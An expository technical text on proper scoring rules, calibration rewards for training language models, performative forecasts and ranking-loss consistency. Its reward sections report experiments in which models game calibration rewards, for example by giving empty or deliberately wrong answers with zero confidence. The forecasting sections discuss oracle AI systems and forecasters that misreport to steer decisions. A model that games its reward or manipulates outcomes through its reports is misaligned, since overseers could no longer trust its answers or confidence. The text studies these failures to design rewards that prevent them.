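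The variance is not elicitable. Suppose one parcel will certainly arrive in 1 day and another in 11. Both delivery times have variance zero, so a loss that elicits the variance must make zero the best report for each. Now suppose the courier does not know which parcel is which, and a given parcel is equally likely to be either. The expected loss of any report is the average of its expected losses in the two certain cases, so zero is still the best report, even though the variance is now 25.

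The same argument rules out any property that can have the same value for two distributions but a different value for their mixture. Reid and Williamson cite a theorem by Lambert and colleagues showing that this is the only obstacle when the property is continuous and nowhere locally constant and the distributions are over finitely many outcomes. One can still obtain the variance indirectly by asking for the mean of the delivery time and the mean of its square, scoring each report by squared error, and computing the variance from the answers.

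For a yes-or-no event, the theorem allows only quantities that always rise or always fall as p increases. Such a quantity is p on another scale, and most classifiers output a quantity of this kind.

### Proper losses and calibrated losses

A classifier usually produces a score f that can be any real number, and a link function relates the scores to probabilities. Reid and Williamson call a proper loss combined with a link a composite loss. If the loss is a differentiable function φ of the margin, the engineers cannot choose the link freely. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

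q = φ′(−f)/(φ′(−f) + φ′(f)).

For the logistic loss, the formula that converts a score f into a probability is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the loss equals the log score of that probability. For the exponential loss, the formula is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)). Applying the logistic formula to a model trained with the exponential loss would turn an 80% chance into 67%. For the hinge loss, whose scores do not determine probabilities, the formula returns 1/2 for every score between −1 and 1.

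A calibrated loss, as defined in the last section, penalizes predictions on the wrong side of one threshold, 1/2. Reid and Williamson extend the definition to any threshold c and prove that a loss on probabilities is strictly proper if and only if it is calibrated at every c between 0 and 1. If some report q other than the true probability p also minimized the expected loss, the loss would not penalize being on the wrong side of a threshold c between p and q, so it would not be calibrated at c. For a differentiable proper loss, calibration at c means that w(c) is not zero. Estimating probabilities is therefore harder than classification, and every strictly proper loss is also calibrated for classification.

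### Grading answers right or wrong

Developers often train language models on questions with checkable answers, paying a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the first is right with probability p. If the model gives it with probability q, the expected reward is

p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which is 1 minus the expected absolute error. Right-or-wrong grading is thus the improper score from the start of this section. The best policy always gives the likelier answer, however slim its lead, which maximizes accuracy but leaves the model's output probabilities useless as a guide to its uncertainty.

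*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a repair for questions with a fixed list of options. The developers sample an option a, but subtract the model's own probability for it, p_a, from the reward c_a, which is 1 if a is right and 0 if not. The expected update to the model is then

Σ_a (c_a − p_a)·∇p_a = −½·∇Σ_a (c_a − p_a)²,

half a step down the gradient of the Brier score.

Open-ended questions have no such list, but a model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that right-or-wrong grading never makes "I don't know" the best response, since it scores 0 and a guess might score 1. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. A model that abstains when unsure will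 therefore rank below an otherwise identical one that guesses, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra tests for hallucination can offset this while the main benchmarks stay as they are.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 9 points at t = 0.9. An answer that is right with probability p then earns p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p > t. Up to a scale factor, this scoring rule is the threshold loss from above with c = t.

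### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence q along with its answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

Properness alone is not enough to show that this works, because it assumes that p is fixed and the forecaster chooses only q. A language model also chooses the answer, and therefore p. It can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, so the reward for correctness must outweigh the incentive to do this.

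For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer with probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected score by reporting p as its confidence, and that score is p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

With the log score as the penalty, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) when the reported confidence is honest. This is 0 at p = 0 and about −0.19 at p = 0.5. An answer that is certain to be wrong therefore has a higher expected reward than one with any other chance of being right below about 65%. The table gives the expected reward at honest confidence for four reward schemes, including one that doubles the Brier penalty.

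| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness only | Brier penalty | Doubled Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Suppose the reward is λ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a proper scoring penalty on the stated confidence. When that confidence equals the true probability p of being right, the expected reward is λp − H(p), where H(p) is the expected penalty. This never falls as p rises if H′(p) ≤ λ everywhere. Because H is concave, its slope is largest near p = 0. For the Brier score that slope is 1, so λ = 1 is the smallest value that works. For the log score the slope is infinite, so no finite λ is enough.

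### The experiments

Damani and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

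| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its calibration error and Brier score are both 0.37, the same as for a model that is 63.0% accurate and always reports 100% confidence. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because about 90% of its answers there were right.

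A calibration error of 0.03 does not by itself show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that attached a confidence of 62.1% to every answer would have a calibration error of zero. That model's Brier score would be 0.235, against 0.21 for the trained one, so the trained model does distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, but only moderately. It gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

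Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues just prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error only fell from 0.37 to 0.34. On the six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, the Brier-trained model was the best calibrated of those compared, but its error of 0.21 is still large.

They also tested whether the reward could encourage wrong answers. When they rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. In a toy task, the model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next, or could reply "−1" with zero confidence. With the log penalty it replied "−1" almost every time, while with the Brier penalty it predicted properly and was right 34.4% of the time.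 On HotpotQA, however, the log penalty did little harm (accuracy was 59.5% and calibration error 0.07), so training does not always find the bad policy that a reward favours.

### How heavy the penalty can be

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, let the rewards for right and wrong answers be any smooth functions f(q) and g(q) of the stated confidence q. If the scheme is proper and a right answer stated with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one, then answers more likely to be right never earn less in expectation. An answer that is right with probability p, stated with honest confidence, earns p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p) on average, and under a proper scheme the slope of this expression is f(p) − g(p). Because f never falls and g never rises, the slope is nonnegative everywhere if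 it is nonnegative near zero. The plain Brier reward just meets the second condition, since f(0) = g(0) = 0. Doubling the penalty makes f(0) = −1, and an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, then earns more on average than an answer with some chance, but less than an even one, of being right.

In experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy where this analysis predicts. On HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, replacing correctness-only training with the doubled penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to nearly zero. On easier mathematics and the unmodified HotpotQA, it fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who made the penalty slightly heavier and tested only on easier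 sets like these might miss the problem. The plain Brier penalty kept accuracy within about two percentage points of correctness-only training on every set.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. A reward scheme can be built by setting the same question at every threshold t, having the model answer whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t, and adding up the points with a nonnegative weight on each t. Tan and colleagues prove that every scheme meeting their condition arises this way, up to constants added to the two rewards. With a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses ∫₀^q 2t dt = q², which is exactly the Brier reward.

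The theorem that calibration does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible policy, which actual training may not reach. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on mathematics with the reward of Damani and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 54.8%, against 56.9% with correctness-only training, and a calibration error of 0.22, against 0.40. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the loss of accuracy was larger (52.1% against 59.5%) and the improvement in calibration error was smaller (0.29 against 0.35).

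Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state a confidence r in its reasoning. It subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² from the reward for right answers and a multiple of r² from the reward for wrong ones. Both models were more accurate and better calibrated with it than with the plain Brier reward. But the extra terms make the score improper. If both multiples are 1, a model whose answer is right half the time maximizes its expected reward by stating 40% confidence in the answer. Part of the gain may come from this lowering of stated confidence, which would offset the models' usual overconfidence but hurt a model that wasn't overconfident.

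No scoring rule extends the guarantee to questions unlike those in training. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the Brier score alone, keeping the answers fixed to remove any incentive to answer wrongly. On trivia and search-engine questions like those in training, calibration error fell from 42.0% to 15.7%. On school mathematics problems, the trained model's error was 33.3%, slightly worse than the untrained model's 32.2%.

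Replacing the yes-or-no outcome with an estimated probability of error worked better. The estimate came from sampling several answers to each question, measuring how much they varied, and converting that variation into a probability with a curve fitted to held-out data. The reward was based on the absolute difference between the model's stated uncertainty and this estimate. Absolute error does no harm here because the model is matching a probability rather than a single outcome. Calibration error fell to 7.2% on the familiar questions and 3.2% on the mathematics questions.

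## Forecasts that change what they predict

A language model influences p, the probability of being right, by choosing which answer to give. Other forecasts change p because people read them. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money and cause one. Properness gives no guarantee here, because it only concerns how different reports q score at the same p.

The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote a paper in 1956 on how to pay weather forecasters so that they give their actual probabilities, as he later described it in a letter (McCarthy, 1981). The paper states the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event, as quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). This assumption is safe for tomorrow's rain, but not for inflation,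 elections or bank runs. Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences its own outcome.

Suppose that reporting q makes an event happen with probability f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q. The target is now a self-consistent forecast, one that equals the probability it brings about. Solving f(q) = q gives q = 1/3. The proxy is still the expected Brier loss, with f(q) now in place of p:

f(q)·(1 − f(q)) + (q − f(q))².

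The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the report is from the event's actual probability. The loss is 0.222 + 0 = 0.222 at q = 1/3 and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2 at q = 0. It simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2q², so the best report is zero, even though the event then happens a fifth of the time. If p were fixed, the first part would be constant. Here p depends on the report, so the forecaster can lower the total loss by giving a less accurate report that makes the event more predictable.

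### How false the best report can be

For a general proper rule with lowest-loss curve H, the expected loss of reporting q is H(q) + (f(q) − q)·H′(q). Setting its derivative to zero gives

q − f(q) = f′(q)·H′(q)/H″(q).

A self-consistent forecast can therefore be optimal only if it has no influence at that point, or if H peaks there. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, this coincidence has probability zero for any number of outcomes. They are interested in "oracle" AI systems, which would only answer questions and might therefore be safer than systems that act.

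For the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(q)·(q − 1/2). If the slope of f never exceeds α, the error is at most α/2. In the example above this bound is 0.2, which is exactly the error of reporting zero. In simulations with two outcomes and linear f, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst error matched this bound for slopes up to 0.5. They also generated random linear worlds with five outcomes and solved 948 of them. The best report was on average 0.100 away from the resulting probabilities, equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and 0.152 away from the self-consistent forecast. Results from random matrices are little guide to how strongly real forecasts influence events, but they show that the problem is not confined to contrived cases.

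For two outcomes, the formula also suggests reducing the error by choosing a curve for which H′/H″ is small everywhere. With H(q) = −e^(kq)/k, the ratio is 1/k and the error is at most α/k. At k = 40, the best report in the example is 0.35, and the event then happens with probability 0.34. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such rules can bring the best report arbitrarily close to the probability it causes. The person asking for the forecast only needs to know an upper limit on its influence.

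The drawback is extremely uneven stakes. At k = 40, the weight on a threshold of 2/3 is almost 800 times the weight on 1/2, so a forecaster has little reason to be careful about probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the limit on the influence. The geometry suggests why. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and H is a dome above it. For the error to be small, the dome's slope must change quickly, relative to its own size, in every direction. The contour lines in the middle of the triangle must then curve so sharply that each closes into a tiny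 loop around the peak. But the dome has only one peak, and most points are too far from it to lie on such a loop.

### Audits and repeated outcomes

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds a fine for misreporting. In one of Chan's models, the event has an original probability p₀, and the forecast moves it a fraction α of the way towards q. The running example fits this model, with p₀ = 1/3 and α = 0.4. If the expected fine is (k/2)·(q − p₀)² and is large enough to give the problem a single peak, the best report under the Brier score is

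p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

or 0 or 1 if this falls outside the range. In the example, the report rises from 0 without audits to 0.28 at k = 2 and 0.32 at k = 10, but never reaches 1/3. Close to p₀ the fine is almost flat, while the score still rewards a small lie. Chan proves that no strictly proper rule avoids this, whatever the size of the fine, unless p₀ is 0, 1/2 or 1.

Paying a fixed salary and keeping the audits does work, because the fine is then the only part of the forecaster's pay that depends on the forecast. But the auditor must be able to discover p₀, and the forecaster must care about the fine. Chan says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The forecast that avoids the fine may also be wrong. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts pull the probability towards 1/2, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. If p₀ is 0.8 and the forecaster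 reports 0.8, the event happens only 69% of the time.

Boeken and colleagues instead remove the unpredictability term from the loss. Suppose that the same forecast applies to two independent cases, with outcomes y₁ and y₂ equal to 1 or 0. Their estimator then reduces to a penalty of

(y₁ − q)·(y₂ − q),

whose average is exactly (f(q) − q)². In the running example that is 0.04 for a report of zero and 0 for a report of 1/3. Adding up the same product for each outcome extends the method to three or more. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers only rules that score a single outcome. The person asking needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, which is feasible for patients but not for a presidential election.

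### No self-consistent forecast, or several

The forecaster can instead learn from past outcomes while treating them as fixed. A forecaster who starts at 0 in the example sees the event happen 20% of the time and reports 0.2. The event then happens 28% of the time, and the reports continue through 0.28 and 0.312 towards 1/3. Oesterheld and colleagues favour such methods, which converge to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. In this two-outcome case, a slope below 1 is enough. The designer must ensure that training never rewards the forecaster for a forecast's effect on the outcome.

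A self-consistent forecast does not always exist. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, answered with fixed-point theorems showing that if f is continuous, some forecast q satisfies f(q) = q. But f can jump. In an example by Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 1/2, and distancing always prevents them. Any forecast of 1/2 or less is then followed by many cases and any higher one by few, so no forecast is self-consistent.

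Randomizing the forecast avoids this problem. If a forecaster announces 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability, there will be many cases half the time, and the forecasts will pass any test that treats the two numbers alike. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can find randomized forecasts that pass a chosen set of such tests, with an error that shrinks at a rate of 1/√n over n observations. The result requires only that outcomes be bounded, so people's responses need not change smoothly with the forecast.

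A forecast can pass these tests without being useful. Perdomo also shows that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest loss of all the alternatives. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank run in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, with expected Brier losses of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Choosing the most accurate forecast rules out 60% but doesn't settle the choice between 10%, where the bank will probably survive, and 90%, where it will probably fail. The exponential rule above would favour 90%, and its mirror image would favour 10%.

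Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, sees this freedom to choose as the main danger, since a capable system could learn to use it. Heitzig objects to asking how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer, because this describes the wrong world, given that somebody does read it. Heitzig instead proposes reporting a set of probabilities picked by a fixed rule. The rule picks the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from readers acting on any subset of it, including the empty set, which stands for no answer.

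In Heitzig's example, a start-up has self-consistent chances of success of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and a chance of 0.4 if the forecaster says nothing. Suppose that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and that the reaction to a range always lies within the span of reactions to its individual values. If the forecaster must give an interval, it then runs from 0.1, the value that repeated forecasting would reach starting from 0.4, up to 0.4 itself. A variant that includes all three self-consistent values runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives the founder very little information. Either way, the forecaster must predict the reactions to many forecasts it never gives, and no outcome will test those predictions.

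### Forecasts that guide a decision

Often a forecast affects the outcome only through an action that someone takes in response. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster could give one probability of many cases with distancing (0) and another without it (1). Publishing these probabilities changes neither. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when conditioning on the action blocks every link between forecast and outcome. The actions must therefore be described in enough detail to block these links. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants. Forecasts that specify the restaurant but not the meal can still influence what the professor orders.

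Conditioning gives the forecaster a new way to cheat, which Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. Suppose a clinic has two treatments, with recovery chances of 50% for A and 25% for B, and always uses the one with the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that A works only 20% of the time, the clinic uses B and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The clinic's records will match the forecast for B, and nobody will test the one for A. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the client always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this for a single forecaster. Boeken and colleagues extend the problem to clients who may respond to a forecast by any rule. Ordinary proper scores can then reward false forecasts even for the action taken, because a client might choose the hard-to-predict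 action whenever the forecast is close to correct.

The client can avoid this problem by randomizing. If the clinic uses the worse-looking treatment once in a hundred times and multiplies the loss by 100 when it does (and by 100/99 otherwise), the expected weighted loss is the sum of the losses for both treatments, whichever one the clinic prefers. Chen and colleagues proposed this kind of weighting in 2011. It requires the client to take every action, including terrible ones, with some known probability, and Hudson doubts that people can commit to that.

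The client can also give the forecaster a stake in the result. Boeken and colleagues give the forecaster the client's utility plus a small proper score. With a utility of 1 for recovery and a score of 0.2 times one minus the Brier loss, an honest forecaster earns 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 on average, while one who steers the clinic to B earns 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The score makes the honest forecast for A strictly best but is too small to make B attractive. McCarthy's letter describes a similar way to get a weather forecaster to run the experiments the client would want, which is in effect to sell the forecaster the client's business. The client must be able to put a number on every outcome, follow the forecasts, and know a minimum gap in expected utility between any two actions. Hudson objects that people often cannot specify their utility, and that an outcome might change what they want or their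 ability to report it honestly.

Hudson's own solution needs no utility function. Two or more forecasters compete, and each receives a proper score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, reports q₁ and q₂, and the Brier score, the first one's expected payment is

(q₂ − p)² − (q₁ − p)²,

where p is the true probability under the chosen action. The term p(1 − p) has cancelled, so neither forecaster gains from a more predictable action. Suppose the clinic believes the more optimistic forecast for each treatment. If both forecasters understate A at 20%, either can switch to 50%, get A chosen and gain 0.09. If both overstate B at 60%, either can correct it without changing the clinic's choice and gain 0.12. In every equilibrium the clinic picks A, and both forecasts for A are right. Forecasts for the unused treatment can still be somewhat wrong. Hudson also proves that, among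 rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that B works 45% of the time, but only one forecaster knows this and the other believes and reports 30%. Both know that A works 50% of the time. The better-informed forecaster can report 51% for B, so that the clinic uses it, and earn 0.15² − 0.06² = 0.019 instead of the zero it would earn by reporting 45%. A forecaster who knows more about one action therefore again has a reason to steer the client towards it.

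Hudson tested the method on small simulated decisions with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training account for each forecast's effect on the choice. When models were trained alone, their accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then fell, while the client's utility levelled off. Under zero-sum training, accuracy and utility both kept improving. They also kept improving when random changes to the network made the competing forecasts differ, which partly tests what happens when forecasters disagree.

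## Ranking many items with a convex loss

In classification, a calibrated convex loss is consistent because the learner can set the score for each input without affecting the others. When a search engine ranks pages A, B and C by score, the learner cannot set the gap between each pair of scores separately, because the gap between A and C always equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Minimizing a loss may therefore put the three pages in the wrong order, even if it would order every pair correctly when each gap could be set separately.

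### Four ways to grade an ordering

Suppose the engine lists pages A, B and C in that order, and a user finds A and C relevant but not B. The user therefore prefers A to B and C to B. The table shows this list's score on four common measures. NDCG stands for normalized discounted cumulative gain, and AUC for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the list A, B, C |
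|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement (lower is better) | Number of the user's preferences that the list contradicts | 1 |
| Average precision | Share of relevant pages among those listed so far, averaged over the positions of the relevant pages | (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83 |
| NDCG | Sum of (2^relevance − 1)/log₂(1 + position), divided by its highest possible value | (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63) = 0.92 |
| AUC | Probability that a random relevant page is above a random irrelevant one, with ties counting half | 0.5 |

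The best order can depend on the measure. Suppose that 45% of users want only A and 55% want both B and C. The order A, B, C has a higher expected NDCG than B, C, A (0.83 versus 0.78) and a higher expected average precision (0.77 versus 0.70). But B, C, A contradicts the preferences of only 45% of users, compared with 55% for A, B, C.

### Why the best ordering can be intractable

Expected pairwise disagreement can be computed from a graph that has an arrow from one page to another whenever some users prefer the first, weighted by how many do. The best ordering minimizes the total weight of the arrows it contradicts. If majority preferences form a cycle, every ordering contradicts at least one majority. For example, if A beats B by 2 votes, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1, the best ordering is A, B, C, which contradicts only the weakest majority, C over A.

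Three pages have only six orderings to check, but 20 pages have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. *Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) derives its hardness result from the feedback arc set problem, which is to find the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle. The problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. Every problem whose solutions are quick to check would then also be quick to solve, which few researchers believe.

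If a convex loss on page scores were consistent, a computer could usually find the best ordering in polynomial time by minimizing the loss and sorting the pages by score. An approximate minimum would be enough, because there are finitely many orderings and the best is therefore separated from the rest by a fixed amount. But finding the ordering with the least expected pairwise disagreement is NP-hard. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) therefore concludes that no tractable loss is consistent for pairwise disagreement unless P = NP.

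### Failure with little noise

This argument relies on data with many overlapping cycles, and real preferences may be more orderly. Duchi and colleagues therefore consider a low-noise condition, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the sum of the two margins. The data then contain no cycles, and the best ordering is easy to find.

The usual pairwise losses provably still fail. Such a loss sums φ(s_i − s_j) over the observed preferences for i over j, where φ is convex and s_i is the score of item i. The terms may be weighted by the strength of the preference. A variant that asks for a larger gap when the preference is stronger also fails.

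Three pages are enough to show this for the logistic loss. Suppose that out of every 100 comparisons, however many people make,

- A beats B by 11 to 9;
- B beats C by 4 to 0;
- A beats C by 42 to 34.

The margins are 2, 4 and 8, so the low-noise condition holds, and the best ordering is A, B, C. But the logistic loss is lowest at scores of about 0 for A, 0.12 for B and −0.30 for C, which puts B first.

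To see why, suppose A and B have the same score. The gap between their score and C's that minimizes the loss is then ln(46/34), or about 0.30. Raising B's score a little increases the loss on comparisons with A at a rate of (11 − 9)/2 = 1. It reduces the loss on comparisons with C at a rate of 4 × 34/80 = 1.7, because B never loses to C and a wider gap always fits those comparisons better. The total loss falls, so B moves ahead of A even though A wins more of their direct comparisons.

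Minimizing the logistic loss can misrank the pages even when every pair is compared equally often. If people compared each pair 100 times, with the same win rates as before, it would rank the pages by total wins. B would again come first, with 145 wins to A's 110, although A still beats both other pages. However, these margins no longer meet the low-noise condition, which does guarantee that total wins give the right order when the numbers of comparisons are equal.

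The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on the data one expects. *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* notes that pairwise methods work well in practice and argues that the inconsistency result may not be conclusive under other assumptions.

### How many functions a consistent loss must learn

If one score per page is too few, the convex calibration dimension of the target tells us how many numbers would be enough. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, define it as the smallest number d of learned functions for which some convex loss is calibrated. Any rule may turn their d outputs into a decision. The dimension is 1 for predicting a star rating with absolute error as the target, and n − 1 for picking one of n classes with the error rate as the target.

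For pairwise disagreement over r pages, r(r − 1)/2 functions are enough. The expected disagreement of an ordering depends on the data only through the net preference for each pair, meaning how much more often people prefer i to j than j to i. Each net preference is an average, so a model can learn it by minimizing squared error. This makes training easy, but it does not contradict the hardness result. The final decision is still hard because turning the net preferences into the best ordering is again the feedback arc set problem.

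Ramaswamy and Agarwal also prove that a consistent convex loss cannot use many fewer numbers. Roughly, suppose that all possible labels are equally likely, so that all orderings tie, and let u be the d numbers that minimize the expected loss. If the label probabilities change, u remains a minimizer as long as they satisfy d equations, and the ordering chosen from u must then remain optimal. But if such a change makes that ordering better than another one, the opposite change makes it worse. All orderings must therefore stay tied, which requires every net preference to stay at zero. That condition amounts to about r(r − 1)/2 equations, and the d equations must imply all of them, so d must be at least about r(r − 1)/2.

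| Target, for r pages | Functions needed | Functions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | r(r − 1)/2 − 2 | r(r − 1)/2 |
| Average precision | r(r − 1)/2 − 4 | r(r + 1)/2 |
| NDCG | – | r |

Ranking 100 pages with a consistent convex loss requires learning at least 4,948 functions for pairwise disagreement and 4,946 for average precision. Average precision needs so many because the value of a relevant page depends on how many relevant pages are above it, so the expected score depends on how often two pages are relevant to the same user.

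The lower bounds exceed r only when there are at least five pages. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012) had already proved that, for methods that sort by one score per page, no convex loss is calibrated for average precision. A convex loss that isn't calibrated may still give a partial guarantee. *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates (2018)* studies such guarantees, including for average precision.

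Nonconvex losses have problems of their own. Usunier and Calauzènes show in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* that if some convex method with one score per item is consistent, then a regression-based method is too. When regression is not consistent, there are data distributions for which every consistent loss has local minima where training can get stuck. The best scores can also jump when the features change slightly.

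### NDCG and complete preferences

NDCG avoids these problems because its expected value is a sum with one term per page. Let G_j be the gain 2^relevance − 1 of page j for a given user, and let Z be the highest total that any ordering could reach for that user. The expected NDCG is

Σ_j E[G_j/Z]/log₂(1 + position of page j).

Earlier positions carry more weight, so the best ordering simply sorts the pages by E[G_j/Z]. Regression on G_j/Z is therefore consistent. So is the convex loss

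Σ_j (G_j/Z)·Σ_l φ(s_j − s_l),

if φ is convex, nonnegative, differentiable and non-increasing, with φ′(0) < 0.

Dividing by Z can change the ranking. In the example with two groups of users, B is relevant to more people than A, so regression on relevance alone would put B first. But Z is 1 for users who want only A and 1.63 for the others, so E[G/Z] is 0.45 for A and 0.55/1.63 = 0.34 for B. Sorting by these values puts A first, which maximizes expected NDCG.

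This method needs every user to rate every page. Duchi and colleagues point out that such ratings are expensive and unreliable, while search users typically click on one or two results and people are quite good at comparing two items. The researchers propose combining many partial judgments about the same query before fitting the scores.

Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, show that combining judgments can make consistency possible where it otherwise would not be. Their target ranks items by normalized wins. Item i's score is the share of each other item's losses that were to i, summed over those items. With three or more items, no convex loss on single comparisons is consistent for this target.

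Their proof uses a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with any positive frequencies. Each item accounts for all the defeats of one other item, so all three tie. A tiny change in the data can make any ordering the right one, so a consistent loss must have minimizers compatible with every ordering. Since the minimizers of a convex function form a convex set, equal scores must be among them. This is true even when nearly all the comparisons are C beating A. In the limit where they all are, equal scores must still minimize the loss, so scoring C above A cannot reduce it.

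Grouping the comparisons into batches, each with at least as many comparisons as there are items, solves the problem. The method computes the normalized wins within each batch, discards batches in which some item never lost, and fits the scores to the remaining normalized wins by squared error. The average of the normalized wins over the remaining batches is exactly the target.

The choice of target still matters. In the example with 100 comparisons, the normalized wins are 1.91 for A, 0.79 for C and 0.30 for B. The resulting order (A, C, B) differs from both the order that minimizes pairwise disagreement and the order that minimizes the logistic loss.

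### AUC and the hinge loss

AUC applies to items with a yes-or-no label, such as emails that are spam or legitimate. The best ordering sorts the emails by η, their probability of being spam. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) shows that the logistic and exponential losses on pairs are consistent for AUC. If the excess surrogate risk is t, the AUC is within √t of the best possible for the exponential loss and within 2√t for the logistic loss.

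Why does the logistic loss work here, when it failed on the three pages? Take two emails with spam probabilities η and η′, and suppose that exactly one is spam. The odds that it is the first are η(1 − η′)/(η′(1 − η)), so the best gap between their scores is

ln(η/(1 − η)) − ln(η′/(1 − η′)).

Giving each email the score ln(η/(1 − η)) therefore produces the best gap for every pair at once, whereas no set of scores could reproduce the three pages' win rates.

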